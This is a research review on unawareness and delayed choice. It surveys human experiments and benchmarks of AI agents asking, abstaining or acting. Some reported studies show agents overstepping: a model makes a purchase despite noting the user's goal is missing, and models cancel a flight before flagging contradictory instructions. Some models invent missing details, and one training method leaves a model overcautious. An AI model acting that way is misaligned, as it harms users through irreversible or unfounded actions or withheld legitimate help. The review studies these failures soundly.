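De Araujo concludes that exposure to unawareness makes people more cautious only about related risks. The evidence for this is weak because the two effects (about 6 and 2 points) differ by less than the margin of error. People were also less likely to understand the odds when the bet used the list (75% answered correctly, compared with 87% for the coin), though de Araujo estimates that this explains only about a tenth of the effect.

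The effect came almost entirely from people who overestimated their share by less than most participants did. De Araujo treats them as more aware of their own unawareness, but they may just have been better at estimating. The puzzle also involves only mild unawareness, since there are 220 ways to choose three cards from 12 and a participant with enough time could have checked them all. She is more like the person in West's model, who only needs more time to think, than like Hal.

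### Unknown outcomes and new beliefs

Karni and Vierø describe a person's attitude to the unknown by a single number, u(N). Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, asked 109 Chinese students to choose between imaginary gambles, then to choose again with some zero outcomes changed to "unknown". The majority preference reversed in 3 of 13 problems, with a shift of 22 percentage points each time.

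In one of these problems, 67% of the students preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 yuan to a 34% chance of 2,400. Only 45% did when failing to win the 2,500 meant an unknown outcome instead of nothing. But in another problem, making the same change to a 25% chance of 3,000 yuan raised the share who chose it over a 20% chance of 4,000 from 30% to 52%. If u(N) were always below the value of getting nothing, that share should have fallen. The students had no money at stake, so we can't tell whether they would react this way to real unknowns.

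Reverse Bayesianism has done better in experiments. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic departure from it when an unforeseen change left parts of the old situation in place. When the whole situation might have changed, participants eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. Piermont's rule for surprises allows a similar change, which he calls a paradigm shift. These results cover how people revise their beliefs after a surprise, not how much they would pay to wait for one.

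### Paying for flexibility when every option is known

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, measured what people would pay to have more options. They recruited 239 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A "low" contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, and a "high" contract paid 40 cents for 50. A "flexible" contract let the worker choose either target during the session. Workers tried all three, then chose between pairs of contracts with various extra payments attached. One of these choices determined the contract for their last session.

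Dean and McNeill excluded 115 workers whose answers made them seem inattentive, such as those who turned down an extra 50 cents, more than any contract could earn. Of the remaining 124, 35% would give up money to have the flexible contract instead of either of the others. When Dean and McNeill also offered low targets of 15, 10 and 5 sums, 48% strictly preferred flexibility for at least one target. Only 6% preferred to have fewer options. Workers would pay only about 4 cents on average to add the 20-sum option to the high contract.

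People who paid for an option were also more likely to use it. In the earlier session with the flexible contract, 37% of those who strictly preferred it to the high contract had stopped at the low target, compared with 9% of the rest. Dean and McNeill think workers were unsure how they would feel about the effort. They considered whether workers instead feared running out of time, but those who had worked too slowly to finish 50 sums were less likely to want flexibility.

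In a second experiment, Dean and McNeill added uncertainty by making the high target either 30 or 70 sums, with equal probability. Workers would learn which before they started. Of the 61 workers who passed the attention checks, 41% strictly preferred flexibility, compared with 23% when they knew the target would be 30 and 16% when they knew it would be 70. Uncertainty can therefore make people want flexibility even when they know every option, as Kreps's theory predicts.

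Workers couldn't submit a contingent plan in either experiment. In the first, such a plan would have depended on how energetic the worker felt, which nobody else could check. Letting her judge this herself would have amounted to giving her the flexible contract. In the second, the plan "the high target if it is 30, otherwise the low one" would have been easy to write and carry out. A worker unsure only about the target should have valued this plan as much as flexibility.

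### Deciding now or a week later

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, studied delay directly. The 357 participants from across the United States could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. All vouchers arrived on the same date, so waiting to decide didn't delay the reward.

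In one group, both vouchers were worth $1 less to people who waited, and in another, to people who decided at once.

| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 (120) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone wanted to know whether people disclose personal data because the reward tempts them or because they are uncertain about the risks. People who expect to be tempted should pay to choose the private voucher early, while people who are uncertain should pay to wait. In the experiment, 14% paid to wait and 10% paid to choose privacy early, and charging for early decisions changed behaviour much more than charging for delay. Cofone concludes from these results that uncertainty matters more than temptation.

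The 10% figure excludes another 29% who gave up $1 to choose disclosure at once. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of temptation, because taking the larger voucher early doesn't protect anyone from being tempted by it. But an estimate of k has to count everyone who paid to decide early, which is 39%. If the three groups were otherwise alike, k was at least $1 for about 14% of people, between zero and $1 for another 7%, and zero or negative for the remaining 78%. Cofone suggests that some people chose at once to avoid the trouble of coming back to the decision. If so, their choices reflect the value of waiting minus that trouble, and a person could have valued the information and still refused to wait for it.

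Here, too, participants couldn't commit to a plan such as "the $7 voucher if the website has no link to a company, otherwise the $5 one". They may have worried about uses of their data that they couldn't foresee, and Cofone's explanation emphasises how little people know about such uses. But these would be unknown consequences of two familiar options, and a plan that depended on which voucher they would later prefer could have covered those consequences.

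### The test that is still missing

None of these experiments tests whether people will still pay to delay a decision when they can commit to any contingent plan. Ma and Schipper's participants faced hidden prizes, and de Araujo's participants missed solutions to a puzzle, but neither group could pay to delay a decision. Dean and McNeill's workers could pay to choose their target later, and Cofone's participants could pay to choose their voucher later, but both groups knew all their options from the start.

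A direct test would have to combine these features. For example, an experimenter could adapt Dean and McNeill's design so that new contracts sometimes appeared between the first choice and the work session. She would offer to carry out any plan a worker wrote, and use Piermont's procedure to find how much money the worker would want to commit to it, without mentioning a new contract. Workers who had seen new contracts appear in earlier rounds should ask for more than those who hadn't. For a fair comparison, both groups would need equally good reasons to be unsure about the contracts they already knew.

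## When trained AI agents ask, abstain or go ahead

Experimenters can pay people to commit early or charge them for waiting. They usually test trained agents (AI systems that learned how to choose through training) more simply, by removing something the agent needs and counting how often it asks, abstains or goes ahead. Most of these agents are language models, which produce text and can also operate tools such as a search engine. A count of how often an agent asks or abstains means little by itself, because going ahead is sometimes the better choice.

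### When asking pays

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the agent, a wrong one costs c, and asking a question costs q. If the agent goes ahead with its best guess, which is right with probability p, it can expect p − (1 − p)c. If the reply to its question would always lead it to the right answer, asking is worth 1 − q. It should therefore ask if

p < 1 − q/(1 + c)

If the penalty is 0.1 for a question and 1 for a mistake, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. Raising the mistake penalty to 9 raises this threshold to 99%, while raising the question penalty to 0.5 instead lowers it to 75%. The threshold also falls if replies may be useless. When only half of them help, the average penalty per useful reply doubles, and the 95% threshold becomes 90%.

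Abstaining is a weaker alternative because it never produces a right answer, so we can value it at 0. It beats guessing only if p is below c/(1 + c), which is 50% when the penalty for a mistake is 1 and 90% when it is 9. If c is 1 and q is 0.1, an agent that is 80% confident should ask if somebody can reply and answer if nobody can.

### Acting without knowing the task

An agent that hasn't been told its task has an obvious reason to ask. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from recorded runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the agent's earlier actions, what it could currently see and the actions available to it. The situations came from simulations of a household (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Five models each responded ten times to every situation,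 and their instructions allowed them to ask the user a question instead of acting.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also sorted the situations by whether the visible history suggested a next step. If an agent has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the history suggests opening the safe. If it has picked up the phone but not gone anywhere, it still has to choose a destination. In the shop, a page suggests buying only if the agent has already chosen every attribute. Neither kind of situation reveals whether the next step serves the user's goal.

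The table shows how often each model acted. The figures in brackets are for situations with a cue and situations with an unresolved choice. Unclear situations count only towards the overall figure.

| Model | Household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81% (100% / 29%) | 37% (60% / 2%) | 95% (100% / 89%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73% (94% / 14%) | 42% (58% / 14%) | 96% (100% / 92%) |
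| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88% (98% / 58%) | 92% (96% / 88%) | 93% (98% / 87%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% (100% / 95%) | 92% (96% / 92%) | 92% (96% / 88%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% (96% / 77%) | 92% (97% / 88%) | 99% (99% / 99%) |

In the household and science experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash usually asked about the task when they had no cue. In the shop, all five models nearly always acted, even when they still had an attribute to choose.

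Some models wrote that the user's goal was missing and acted anyway. In one situation, the agent had just chosen grey on a page selling curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was not explicitly stated, reasoned that grey was probably a requirement because the agent had just selected it, and clicked "buy now". It acknowledged the missing goal in 73% of its actions in the shop. According to GPT-5.4, which served as a judge, 99% of those actions depended on details of the goal that the model didn't have. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the figures were 96% and 100%. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the missing goal in 1% of its actions in the shop, but it typically returned only about 100 characters of reasoning, so we can't tell how often it noticed.

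Going ahead was not always a mistake. The earlier actions came from an agent that knew its task, so they are evidence of what the task was. Many actions would also have suited several goals. In the science experiments, only 38% of the actions that Qwen3.5-Plus took after acknowledging that details were missing depended on those details. The purchases are harder to defend. Even if an earlier click on grey made grey 90% likely to be right, and a wrong purchase lost only as much as a right one gained, asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the reward by up to 20% of that gain.

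In a second experiment, the agents worked through whole tasks from damaged descriptions and received the full description if they asked a useful question. They asked no questions in 82% of 2,250 episodes. This figure exaggerates the problem, because an agent can learn nearly as much from "kettle shelf" as from "put a kettle in the shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question in the household tasks, yet it succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 95% when it had the full description.

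In the science experiments, the damaged descriptions lacked rules such as which box to use for which result, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84% to 52%. It asked in 21% of the episodes with damaged descriptions and got the full description each time. It failed 62 episodes with the damaged description that it had completed with the full one, and it hadn't asked in 59 of them.

### Finding the right question

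Other studies test separately whether models recognise a gap and whether they ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question itself, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Models asked for clarification even less often when they were also given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

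The real gap may be smaller than the measured one. Most models were worse at recognising unambiguous questions, so they succeeded partly because they readily called any question ambiguous. A user might also prefer one answer that covers all three films to being asked which film they meant.

An agent may detect that information is missing but fail to identify what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on logic, planning and school mathematics problems that each lack one fact. The model has to identify the question that would supply it. Models had difficulty with this even when they could solve the complete problem.

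In software development, a client may leave out many requirements, and pointless questions waste the client's time. *ClarEval* (2026) therefore measures how many missing requirements a coding agent raises before it starts, and penalises redundant questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 programs to build for a simulated client. It scores the agent's answers about the requirements separately from whether its program passes every test, so researchers can distinguish an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote faulty code.

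### When the right answer isn't on the list

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice questions in mathematics and allowed models to abstain. They told the models that a right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and abstaining would earn nothing. To rule out errors from not knowing the mathematics, they also separately analysed the questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right answer was listed. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19% and GPT-4.1-nano in 46%. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, the rate for GPT-5-mini was 42%, compared with 13% in mathematics.

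They then varied the penalty and the instructions. The last column of the table shows the results when the instructions gave the scoring rule but didn't mention that every option might be wrong.

| Model | Penalty 0.5, with warning | Penalty 1, with warning | Penalty 2, with warning | Penalty 1, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
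| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty made almost no difference, but it's not obvious that it should have. With 4 points for a right answer, a model should abstain only if its confidence is below 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that was wrongly 60% confident in an option would choose it under all three penalties. Kim and Jung also cite RiskEval, a test in which models often failed to abstain even when high penalties made abstaining the better choice.

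The warning mattered much more, so a test that mentions missing answers measures something different from one that doesn't.

Including "none of the above" among the choices also raises the possibility that the right answer is missing, but how much this helps depends on the other choices. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models picked "none of the above" in 93–100% of lists whose other choices were drawn at random. They picked it in 79–88% of lists with plausible wrong answers from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and in only 7–37% of lists built from European Court of Human Rights cases.

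*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that ChatGPT-4o recognised that no answer was correct in about 60% of questions and picked an answer in the rest. Another test, *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), also gave credit to models that supplied the right answer themselves. This is useful because naming the missing option goes further than abstaining.

### When the needed tool is missing

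An agent that works through tools has fewer options when a tool is missing. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) gave models requests that required a tool they didn't have. For each request, the model could answer directly, call a tool, ask for more information or admit that it couldn't help. In one example, the user asks for a student's grades but the only tool retrieves other student records.

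When a request came with no tools, Llama 3.1 70B still chose to call one in 57% of cases, Qwen 2.5 72B in 23% and GPT-4o in 26%, though GPT-4o was tested on only 18 such requests. In other cases, the right tool was available but the user had left out a detail it required. Several models asked for the missing detail more than half the time, but they often made it up instead.

These models are now old. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in simulated environments where actions have consequences. It used 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. To pass a pair, an agent has to complete the feasible task and, in the other, explicitly refuse or ask for clarification before taking the action. An agent that always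 acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

On average the models passed 46% of pairs, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. They passed 67% of pairs in which the change removed a tool, 51% in which it removed a necessary detail from the request, and 28% in which it introduced conflicting evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always abstained when the tool was removed from a task they could complete with it. One likely reason missing tools are easier to handle is that the agent can compare the request with a complete list of its tools, but has no list of the details a user should have given.

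In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other.

Models that were good at completing tasks weren't reliably good at stopping. On average, they passed 81% of the feasible tasks and 59% of the infeasible ones. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

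### Abstention and training for reasoning

Sometimes the agent has no way of finding the answer, or the question has none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions to test 20 models on such cases. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some lack a necessary fact. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for the missing fact.

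Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger versions of Llama abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. The scores depend on a language model judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Developers train reasoning models to write out their steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the training had made their answers more accurate. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason improved its accuracy further but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

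The models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were definite, so the failure seems to come late in the process. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In AbstentionBench, instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, without making them abstain much more often when they shouldn't.

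The 24% figure is for two open models from early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The figure shows that training for reasoning can reduce abstention, but we can't apply it to current models.

### Settling on an option too early

An agent can also stop looking too soon even when it has everything it needs. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better. A standard learning algorithm, which gives extra credit to the option it has tried less, explored both and then mostly chose the better one. The language models settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was the worse one in many of the 30 runs.

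In that test, the agent knew both options from the start. An agent that searches the web for an obscure fact has to think of places to look, which is closer to searching for a missing option. According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, began when the agent didn't find a good direction. On GAIA, where agents more often fail when putting their findings together, the figure was about 6%. So settling early on one direction matters most in tasks where it isn't clear where to start.

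*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, within a single decision, an agent's preferred action changed six times on average before it stabilised, typically about halfway through the written reasoning. Before that point, 68% of sentences were about interpreting the situation, compared with 29% afterwards.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measures how settled an agent is by comparing the model's internal activity at the same step in repeated runs. Stable activity doesn't show that the agent settled too early, because correct and confidently wrong behaviour could look equally stable. A prompt about commitment did not improve accuracy.

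### How developers train agents to defer

Many agents learn by imitating recordings of successful work, which does little to teach them to check the task. A model can predict a recorded purchase by comparing the product with the user's request, or just by learning that purchases follow the choice of a colour. Liu, Lin and colleagues trained seven models on such recordings, then changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong. The share of responses that repeated the recorded action rose during training in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. For Llama-3.1-8B in the household environment, it rose from 3% to 43%.

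They countered this by adding a penalty. During training, they substituted a similar but different task and measured, as a ratio, how much harder the recorded response became to predict. The penalty applied whenever this ratio fell below its level before training. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 48% of unfamiliar tasks across the three environments, compared with 43% after ordinary training. The method makes an agent depend more on its task, but it doesn't directly reward asking when the task is missing.

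**Learning to defer.** Developers can instead train a model to hand particular cases to an expert. In one common method, the model divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and an extra choice, "defer". For each training case, its loss is

−log(weight on the right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(weight on "defer")

Suppose that in some type of case, one answer is right 70% of the time, another 30%, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The loss is smallest when the model weights the two answers and "defer" in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, so "defer" gets the largest weight, about 47%. In general, the model learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer. Training requires a record of what the expert would have done in each case. The expert is similar to the mentor in Cohen and Hutter's theory, but the model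 can learn where the expert is unreliable.

**Rewarding abstention.** In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then c is 0 and so is the threshold for abstaining, which means that even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. The developers of the Tülu 3 series of models released a version from each stage of training, and abstention fell in the last stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards of this kind explain the drop.

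If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should abstain when its confidence is below 75%. This works only if its confidence matches how often it is right. The training questions must also include some that have no correct answer. A model trained only on solvable problems may learn to abstain from difficult ones without learning to recognise impossible ones.

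**Training to ask.** Agents are rewarded for questions indirectly, when the answers make later success more likely, so somebody has to answer those questions during training. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to teach agents to ask better questions about incomplete software tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mention a similar project, AskBench, which trains agents to decide whether to ask, using rewards that a program can check.

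Ross and colleagues used examples instead. They first trained a model on ordinary examples of tool use. In one version, they added examples in which the right response was to ask or to admit that the model couldn't help. In another, after the ordinary training, they trained the model to prefer the better of two responses to the same request. The table gives the results for their larger model, which has 8 billion parameters. The table's last two columns come from an older benchmark.

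| Training | Right kind of response | Called a tool when it had none | Correct calls when a tool fitted | No call when no tool fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| With added examples of deferring | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| With preference pairs | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

The added examples made the model too cautious, since it made fewer correct calls when a suitable tool was available. Training on preference pairs avoided this for the larger model, perhaps because the pairs included wrong responses as well as right ones and covered many cases where calling a tool was correct. For a model half the size, the share of correct calls still fell from 57.9% to 54.0%.

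## What deferral can and cannot show about awareness

Ross and colleagues found that training can make an agent ask or abstain more often, so frequent deferral doesn't by itself show that an agent recognises the limits of its awareness. We need to define what it means for a trained agent to be unaware of an option before we can say what would be evidence of that recognition.

### What a trained agent can be unaware of

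Suppose an AI agent buys phones for Hal, and z is the best phone for him. The agent may fail to buy z because the shop's ordering tool doesn't offer it, even though the agent's language model could describe z in detail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts and runs its tools. The harness limits what the agent can do, but not what it has in mind. Piermont's logic also separates the two, since Hal can be aware of a phone that isn't available.

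To test for this, researchers can read the harness's list of tools and ask the agent what it would buy if it could order anything. If it answers z, it is aware of the option but lacks a tool for ordering it. AgentAbstain's results for missing tools are little evidence about unawareness, because the models could compare the request with their list of tools.

Or z may have come out after the model's training ended. In that case, describing the phone will help the agent, but naming it won't. Researchers should also ask the agent about a phone they have made up. If it describes that phone just as confidently, its description of z is no evidence that it knows z. Still, an agent may be aware of an option that never appeared in its training. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Rêgo, being aware of a statement can mean being familiar with all the basic statements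 it is built from. By that standard, a model that has read about folding screens and satellite links might be aware of a phone that combines them before anyone makes one.

Finally, the model may have information about z but not retrieve it when deciding. It can describe the phone when someone names it, but leaves it out when Hal asks what to buy. By Steele and Stefánsson's broad test, the agent is unaware of z because it can't factor z into the decision immediately. In Halpern and Rêgo's paper, awareness can also mean being able to work out whether a statement is true within a given time, so an agent could be unaware of something after one minute and aware of it after ten.

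Researchers can test for this by asking the same question many times, or by giving a hint that doesn't name the phone, such as asking for every model from z's manufacturer. They need many attempts, because if z comes up in 3% of runs, it has a 54% chance of not appearing in 20 runs and a 5% chance of not appearing in 100.

Naming z to a person makes her aware of it, and researchers can't undo this. With a trained agent, they can usually put each question to a fresh copy. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), for example, models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the request in a new conversation with no memory of the prediction.

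The kind of gap also determines which kind of deferral could help. If the ordering tool doesn't offer z, the agent should ask someone to change the tool. If z is newer than the agent's training, the agent should wait for news or ask a shop assistant. If the agent has information about z but hasn't thought of the phone, it may only need more time to think, like the person in West's model.

### Rival explanations of deferral

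Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem, because they can't ask an ape whether it knows that it doesn't know something. In one experiment, a researcher hides food in one of several tubes, either in the ape's view or behind a barrier, and the ape can look into the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they haven't seen where the food went, according to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024).

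Apes that look into the tubes before choosing might know when they are ignorant. But they might also have learned that looking leads to rewards, or feel anxious, or look because no tube attracts them strongly enough to make them choose. If the last explanation were right, better food should make an ape choose sooner. In the one published study of great apes that tested this, better food made them look more often, even when they didn't need to. Subias and colleagues remain cautious, since apes may simply enjoy looking at food.

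We can tell explanations of a trained agent's deferral apart in the same way, by finding conditions in which they predict different behaviour. An agent that is only uncertain will stop accepting a penalty to delay once it can commit to a plan that covers everything it expects to learn. If writing the plan takes effort, the agent may still prefer to delay, but it should stop delaying if somebody writes the plan for it. If it doubts that anyone will carry out the plan, it should stop delaying when a reliable program will carry it out.

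Training may also give an agent a habit of hedging. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, models animals that can take a fixed payoff instead of attempting a task, and treats bias and metacognition (awareness of one's own knowledge) as two separate traits. We can separate them in trained agents with a measure that Gondil uses for refusals:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

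Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The hit rate is how often the agent defers when an option is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often it defers when none is. An agent with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 60% has a d′ of 0.59, while one with rates of 30% and 10% has a d′ of 0.76. The second agent defers much less often, but its deferrals are better evidence that an option is missing.

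An agent may also imitate human caution by deferring when a person would probably find the task hard. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested for this with a game in which models could answer a question themselves or delegate it to a teammate. The models had seen how often the teammate was right, and the goal was for the team to get as many correct answers as possible. A model that could sense its own confidence should have delegated the questions it was likely to get wrong.

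Many of the models, released in 2024 and 2025, did this to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length, the correlation between a model's decision to answer and its earlier success on the question was at most 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Visible signs of difficulty, together with the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, often predicted delegation at least as well as its earlier success did. Some models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

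Some models had the opposite habit and rarely delegated, even to a teammate who had always been right. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever did better than its more accurate member would have done alone.

Ackerman tested whether models recognise that they may not know an answer, which is uncertainty rather than unawareness. But imitation could equally explain why a model defers when options may be missing. Models have read many warnings that a list may be incomplete, so they might ask "Is there anything else?" whenever a task resembles the situations in those warnings.

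### Why an agent may not defer

Prompt commitment is just as hard to interpret. An agent may commit because it knows every option, because it is naively unaware, or because waiting isn't worth the trouble.

Past surprises also don't show whether an agent suspects that it is unaware of something. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, a naively unaware agent can repeatedly give up its beliefs when surprised without ever considering that its current beliefs might be incomplete. An introspectively unaware agent may have decided not to investigate. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) applies this to equilibria in which nothing the players observe contradicts their beliefs. In such an equilibrium, a player can keep suspecting that she is unaware of something only if she decides not to investigate further.

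We can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Mentioning z may change the choice of a naively unaware agent, but should not affect one that had already considered and rejected z. An agent that finds waiting too much trouble should start to wait if the stakes are high enough. An agent that suspects z exists but doesn't expect to learn of it in time should start to wait once it has reason to think it will learn of z in time.

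### A test based on the theorems

No published experiment seems to have tested trained agents for the pattern that Piermont's theorems describe. The test below is based on those theorems and hasn't been tried.

In the earlier example of phones x and y and two equally likely networks, the best single option is worth 5 and the best plan is worth 9. Suppose the agent also thinks there is a 25% chance that a phone it can't yet name will appear before the purchase and be worth 4 more than whichever phone it would otherwise buy. Waiting is then worth 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 10.

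Without a plan, k is 10 − 5 = 5. When the agent may write a plan, k falls to 10 − 9 = 1. The drop of 4 is due to uncertainty about x and y. Unawareness can explain at most the remaining 1, as long as waiting has no drawbacks that lower k. It may explain less if, for example, the agent is also paying to avoid writing a plan.

To find out how much of the 1 is due to unawareness, the experimenter would vary four things:

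- Whether the agent may write its own contingent plan, which a program then carries out. As in Piermont's definition, the plan has to name its phones.
- Whether she tells the agent that no phones other than x and y will be on sale. As Halpern and Rêgo showed, an agent can be unsure whether it is aware of everything, and this statement should settle the question only as far as the agent believes it. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the statement is false, k falls from 1 to 0.2 rather than to zero.
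- How often new phones can appear, which the agent learns from earlier rounds. She would invent these phones for the experiment, so that the model can't have read about them.
- The charge for waiting. She would raise it until the agent stops waiting, which gives k.

The table shows the values of k that each explanation predicts. Its last column doubles the chance of a new phone to 50%.

| Explanation | No plan allowed | Plan allowed | Plan allowed, agent believes the list is complete | Plan allowed, new phones twice as likely |
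|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty with full awareness | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty with naive unawareness | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty, and writing a plan costs 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty with introspective unawareness | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained habit of hedging | No stable price | No stable price | No stable price | No stable price |
| Imitation of human caution | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording |

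The second column of prices can't distinguish an introspectively unaware agent from one that dislikes writing plans, because both would pay 1. As long as a plan is allowed, the two agents' prices differ only when the experimenter completes the list or makes new phones more likely. She could also remove the effort of writing a plan by letting the agent list phones now and choose from that list later. To distinguish full awareness from naive unawareness, which the table can't do, she would have to show the agent a phone it had left out.

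Charging for delay helps to show whether an agent waits out of habit. The introspectively unaware agent should wait at a charge of 3 only if it can't write a plan, and at a charge of 0.5 whether or not it can. An agent that waits in 40% of runs whether the charge is 0.5, 3 or 20 isn't weighing the value of waiting. The experimenter would first have to check that the agent responds to charges in simpler choices, since the models that Kim and Jung tested hardly reacted to larger penalties for wrong answers.

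Imitation is the hardest explanation to exclude. People would probably wait more often when a list might be incomplete, so an agent that copied them could produce the same prices as one with introspective unawareness. To make imitation a less likely explanation, the experimenter could remove any wording about missing options and let the agent learn about new phones only from earlier rounds. She could also add warnings that sound serious but leave the odds unchanged. If the warnings change the price and the earlier rounds don't, the agent is responding to the language.

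### Would passing the test show recognition?

Piermont's theorem assumes that an agent's choices follow from what she explicitly knows. We don't know whether a trained agent's choices do, and we can't use the theorem to find out.

A short program could pass the test. It would multiply the share of earlier rounds in which a new phone appeared by the average gain, and pay up to that amount to wait. If new phones appeared in 5 of 20 rounds and each added 4, it would pay up to 1. If the experimenter said the list was complete, it would pay nothing. This is a good policy, but following it doesn't require representing the thought that there is a phone the program can't name. Training could produce something similar in a language model.

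Psychologists have a similar disagreement about animals. Subias and colleagues describe how hard it is to distinguish an animal that is in a state, such as uncertainty, from one that also knows it is in that state. In procedural metacognition, feelings of confidence or doubt guide an animal's behaviour without the animal having a concept of them. Declarative metacognition requires the animal to attribute the state to itself. An opt-out experiment can provide evidence of procedural metacognition without showing whether the animal also has the declarative kind.

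Further tests can still rule out simple policies. Subias and colleagues suggest running several experiments, each testing a different rival explanation, and having animals switch tasks within a session. An agent that has learned only to expect new phones should fail when the missing option is a route or a medical treatment. If its price keeps tracking the chance of a missing option in unfamiliar tasks, it has learned something more general.

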